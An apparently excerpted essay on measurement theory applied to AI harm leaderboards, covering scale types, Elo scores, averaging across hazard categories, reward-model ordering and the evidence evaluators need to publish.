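An evaluator who scores each category of hazard separately may still want one overall figure. Suppose X leads Y by 60 points on weapons and trails by 40 on harassment, where a higher score means more harm. X's average lead is 10 points, so X looks slightly more harmful. Doubling every harassment score makes X trail by 80 there, so its average lead becomes −10 and Y looks more harmful.

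*Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* quotes the measurement theorist Fred Roberts, who specifies that a statement combining several scales must keep its truth value under admissible changes to every one of them. If each category has its own interval scale, a comparison of X's and Y's averages across categories fails this test because the scales' units can change separately. Changing a scale's zero does not affect the comparison, since it shifts both averages by the same amount.

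Suppes and Zinnes analyse the similar claim that everyone's weight and height add up to the same constant. This claim is meaningless if the units of weight and height can change independently, but a claim of the same form is meaningful for two difference scales, whose units are fixed. The evaluator could therefore make her average meaningful by requiring that 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1 in both categories.

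That satisfies the formal test but does not make the units comparable in harm. If more consistent judges made the harassment comparisons and the odds there were squared as a result, X would trail by 80 points on harassment under the same formula, and the order of the averages would reverse again. Averaging win rates does not avoid this, because X's average win rate over Y would fall from 51.4% to 48.6% even though neither system had changed.

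Some conclusions need no common unit. If X scored higher than Y in both categories, it would have the higher average whatever the units and weights. When the categories disagree, as here, the evaluator can still show how the result depends on the weights. With the original units, X is ahead if weapons count for more than 40% of the total. With the harassment unit doubled, weapons must count for more than 57%. If they count for between 40% and 57%, which system is ahead depends on the choice of unit.

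She could also ask judges to compare responses across categories, for example a threat with bomb-making instructions. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. They argue that mixing prompts can make verdicts more accurate, because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality. In their worked example, doubling the spread of quality raises the share of correct verdicts from 67.5% to 77.8%. The example assumes that quality lies on one scale and that judges find large differences easier to see whatever the prompts, which would not hold for a judge who can't say whether the threat is worse than the instructions.

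### Do scale types restrict statistics?

Stevens thought that a scale's type should limit the statistics people compute from it. *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (Velleman and Wilkinson, 1993) summarises his 1951 list of permitted statistics. Ordinal scales permit medians, percentiles and rank correlations. Means, standard deviations and ordinary correlations require at least an interval scale, and geometric means require a ratio scale. In the example of model size, the rank correlation between size and harm is 1 for both Elo scores and strengths. The ordinary correlation is 1.00 for Elo scores and 0.96 for strengths.

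The rule is meant to stop arbitrary choices from deciding results. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) illustrates it with a mathematics test that can only rank children. Suppose two boys score 1 and 6 and two girls both score 4. The girls have the higher average, 4 against 3.5. Squaring the scores keeps the children in the same order but gives the boys the higher average, 18.5 against 16. Because the test measures only order, neither comparison shows which group is better at mathematics.

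The best-known criticism of the rule is a comic story by the psychometrician Frederic Lord. In *On the Statistical Treatment of Football Numbers* (Lord, 1953), a retired professor sells cloth shirt numbers from a vending machine. The freshman team buys 1,600 of them and complains that they are too low. A statistician finds that the numbers originally in the machine had a mean of 54.3 and a standard deviation of 16, while the freshmen's numbers average 50.3, which is ten standard errors lower. By an inequality that holds for any distribution, the chance of a random sample averaging this far from the mean is under 1%.

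The professor objects that football numbers only identify players, so nobody may add or multiply them. The statistician replies that the arithmetic works the same way whatever the numbers stand for. He suggests drawing more samples of 1,600 to see how often the average is as far from 54.3 as it was in the original sample. The professor draws over a billion samples and finds only two.

The calculation is valid, and so is the conclusion that someone probably tampered with the machine. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes a good question Stevens asked about such averages, which is whether we are trying to say something about the players. Zand Scholten and Borsboom point out that the statistician's conclusion concerns the machine. The numbers are nominal as labels for players, but they can support an interval scale when used as evidence of how far the machine is biased towards low or high numbers,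 and the test is then consistent with Stevens's rule. The test would not detect every kind of tampering, because removing both the lowest and the highest numbers could leave the average unchanged.

The same distinction applies to a leaderboard. Suppose that judges find X more harmful than Y in 5,300 of 10,000 independent comparisons. If the judges had no overall preference, a result this lopsided would occur far less than once in a million attempts, so the evaluator can be confident about the judging process, namely that the judges tend to find X more harmful. But if the judges simply dislike long answers and X is wordy, they could produce the same result even though X is no more harmful than Y. Even if X is more harmful, its 21-point Elo lead does not measure how much more harmful it is.

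Velleman and Wilkinson object mainly to textbooks and software that base the choice of analysis on the scale type alone. They argue that the type depends on the question being asked, and give the example of a conference raffle in which people received consecutively numbered tickets as they arrived. The winning number was 126. One woman checked it against her ticket, treating it as a label, and then doubted that 126 people had come, treating it as a count. One of the two authors, holding ticket 56, concluded that he had arrived too early to win, which uses only the order of the numbers.

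An Elo score can also serve several purposes. It can rank systems, forecast win rates or, more ambitiously, measure the amount of harm. The woman could treat the ticket number as a count only because she knew how the organisers had handed out the tickets. An evaluator who treats a score as an amount of harm similarly needs to know how harm produces the verdicts, beyond simply intending to measure it.

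Velleman and Wilkinson concede that a conclusion may require a certain type of scale, and recommend checking after the analysis whether the data could reasonably be on that scale. Their dispute with Stevens is largely about when to check. Checking afterwards seems sensible for a leaderboard. Calculating differences between scores does not commit an evaluator to any conclusion, and if she refused to calculate them, she might never notice that one hazard category behaved oddly.

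They also report the statistician John Tukey's argument that treating a nearly perfect interval scale as merely ordinal is wasteful, because a slightly miscalibrated instrument still gives useful information about differences. This is a good argument when the errors are known to be small. Nobody has shown that they are small when Elo gaps are used to measure harm, and the earlier examples of rare disasters suggest that they could be enormous.

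Suppes and Zinnes had already suggested a way to treat scores that fall just short of an interval scale. If the scores of two items are fixed and no other score can move by more than $\varepsilon$ without contradicting a judgement about gaps, the scores approximate an interval scale to within $\varepsilon$. A list of three items may have no finite $\varepsilon$, but they expect $\varepsilon$ to be reasonably small with 20 or more items and no gap much larger or smaller than the rest. A leaderboard of 22 systems might therefore come close to an interval scale if judges' comparisons of gaps were consistent.

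The argument lasted so long because the two camps often talked past each other, a problem that Michell pointed out in 1986, according to Velleman and Wilkinson. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) traces the confusion to rival theories of what measurement is. In the representational theory, which Stevens's rule assumes, numbers represent observed relations, so a conclusion must not depend on which of several equally good sets of numbers is used. In the operational theory, the measurement procedure defines what it measures, so the Elo score is the result of running the evaluation and there is no equally good alternative set of numbers to consider. In the classical theory, measurement discovers how much of a real quantity something has, and the researcher must show that the quantity exists.

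An evaluator who takes the operational view can average her scores freely, but then "harmfulness" means only what her procedure produces. She can't also tell a regulator that the scores show how much damage a system would do. *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology* (Michell, 1997) separates two tasks that such a claim confuses. The scientific task is to show that an attribute is quantitative, and the instrumental task is to build a procedure that estimates its amount. Better prompts, more votes and a better statistical fit all improve the instrument, but they don't show that harmfulness is quantitative.

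### Choosing the least harmful response

Many practical uses of scores do not need an interval scale. Suppose an assistant drafts three replies and a scoring model gives them harm scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 4. The developer sends the reply with the lowest score. Cubing the scores, or replacing them with 1, 2 and 3, leads to the same choice.

Sun and colleagues build on this in their study of reward models, which developers train on pairwise judgements to score new responses. They call a reward model order-consistent if its scores $\hat r$ rank responses as the true rewards $r$ do:

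$$(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2)(r_1 - r_2) > 0$$

for any two responses with different true rewards. A Bradley–Terry reward model aims at something harder, since it also tries to predict how often judges will prefer each response. Sun and colleagues propose a simpler method. They train an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won or lost its comparison, without showing it the rival, and use the classifier's log odds as the score. They tested it against Bradley–Terry in more than 12,000 runs with six language models, and present it as a more flexible alternative.

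There is a proof that a model which agrees closely enough with judges' verdicts will usually agree with the true order. It assumes that judges are right at least half the time and are right more often as the true difference between two responses grows. If judges consistently mistake a calm tone for safety, the model will learn to rank calmer responses as safer.

The order of harm scores is not enough when harm has to be weighed against something else. Suppose a developer subtracts harm from helpfulness. If one reply has 5 units of helpfulness and 2 of harm, and another has 8 and 4, the second scores higher, 4 to 3. Doubling the harm scores preserves their order, but the first reply then scores higher, 1 to 0. The same problem arises when training balances a reward against a penalty for changing the model too much.

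### Reporting win rates directly

An evaluator who wants to compare two systems can publish only the win rate. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) argues for this because a win rate keeps its meaning even if a judge's marks drift or bunch together. Reporting only the win rate requires no link function or additivity, but it doesn't support claims about the size of the difference between the systems. Sood warns that win rates alone are insufficient for absolute safety thresholds.

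Sood's data concern general response quality. A small model, GPT-4.1-nano, scored 480 responses that GPT-5 had also scored, and gave 61% of them exactly 0.85. The two models' scores correlated at only 0.39. But when GPT-4.1-nano gave two responses different scores, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing responses than at measuring the quality of each one.

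A smaller test on pairs of responses to the same prompt gave 84.6% agreement between GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5, but most of the agreement came from easy pairs. Of the 26 pairs that GPT-4.1-nano did not mark as ties, 18 compared an ordinary system with a deliberately unhelpful one, and the two judges agreed on all of them. They agreed on four of the other eight, the rate expected by chance. The test therefore gives no evidence that GPT-4.1-nano is reliable on close comparisons, although eight pairs are too few to show that it is unreliable.

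Sood also calibrates the cheap judge against a small set of trusted verdicts, much as Kargi and Salinas did with human votes. The published margin of error has to include the uncertainty in that calibration, or it will be too narrow.

### What an evaluator should publish

Leaderboards usually print scores or ranks. Braun and Forell (2026), in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models*, recommend also publishing the Elo gaps between neighbours, and explain how to convert them into win rates. Their own test concerned the quality of AI-written profiles of researchers' skills. This advice is useful for safety scores too, but their rule of thumb for interpreting the gaps is not. They treat items less than 50 points apart as practically tied, and a gap above 150 points as a strong difference that users can perceive, for any task.

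Nothing in the Elo formula justifies those labels. A 150-point lead means a win rate of 70%, which could reflect a widely shared but trivial preference for shorter refusals. A "practical tie" of 3.5 points could arise if one system gives a recipe for nerve gas on 1% of prompts, the other never does, and judges split evenly on the rest.

Readers need the table of win rates to check conclusions drawn from the scores. It should give the number of comparisons for each pair, with separate counts for ties and for each order of presentation. For 22 systems, that is at most 462 rows. Readers could then look for cycles, test the Bradley–Terry fit, try another link function and see which pairs were never compared.

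Individual verdicts are more informative still, provided each has a code for the judge, the prompt and the hazard category. Readers can then separate disagreement between judges from differences between prompts, and try other weights for the categories. If some comparisons are repeated, readers can also see how consistent each judge is. If the responses are dangerous, the evaluator can release the verdicts without them.

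The report should also state:

- the question judges answered, including any definition of harm
- the link function, the treatment of ties, and the item or average that fixes the zero
- how large a departure from additivity the votes could have detected
- which responses serve as anchors, and whether they or the judges have changed since the last edition
- how often each system produced a severe failure, counted separately from the pairwise scores.

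Finally, the evaluator should name the scale she claims and give the evidence for it. For an ordinal scale, the win rates may be enough. If she claims that differences in her scores measure differences in harm, she should publish either judgements about those differences or a graded series of responses, along with the range of scores that fits the data. A claim about percentages of harm also requires a justified zero point and a test of ratios. Without that evidence, she can still report that judges found A more harmful than B in 1,280 of 2,000 comparisons, a count that readers can check if they have the verdicts.
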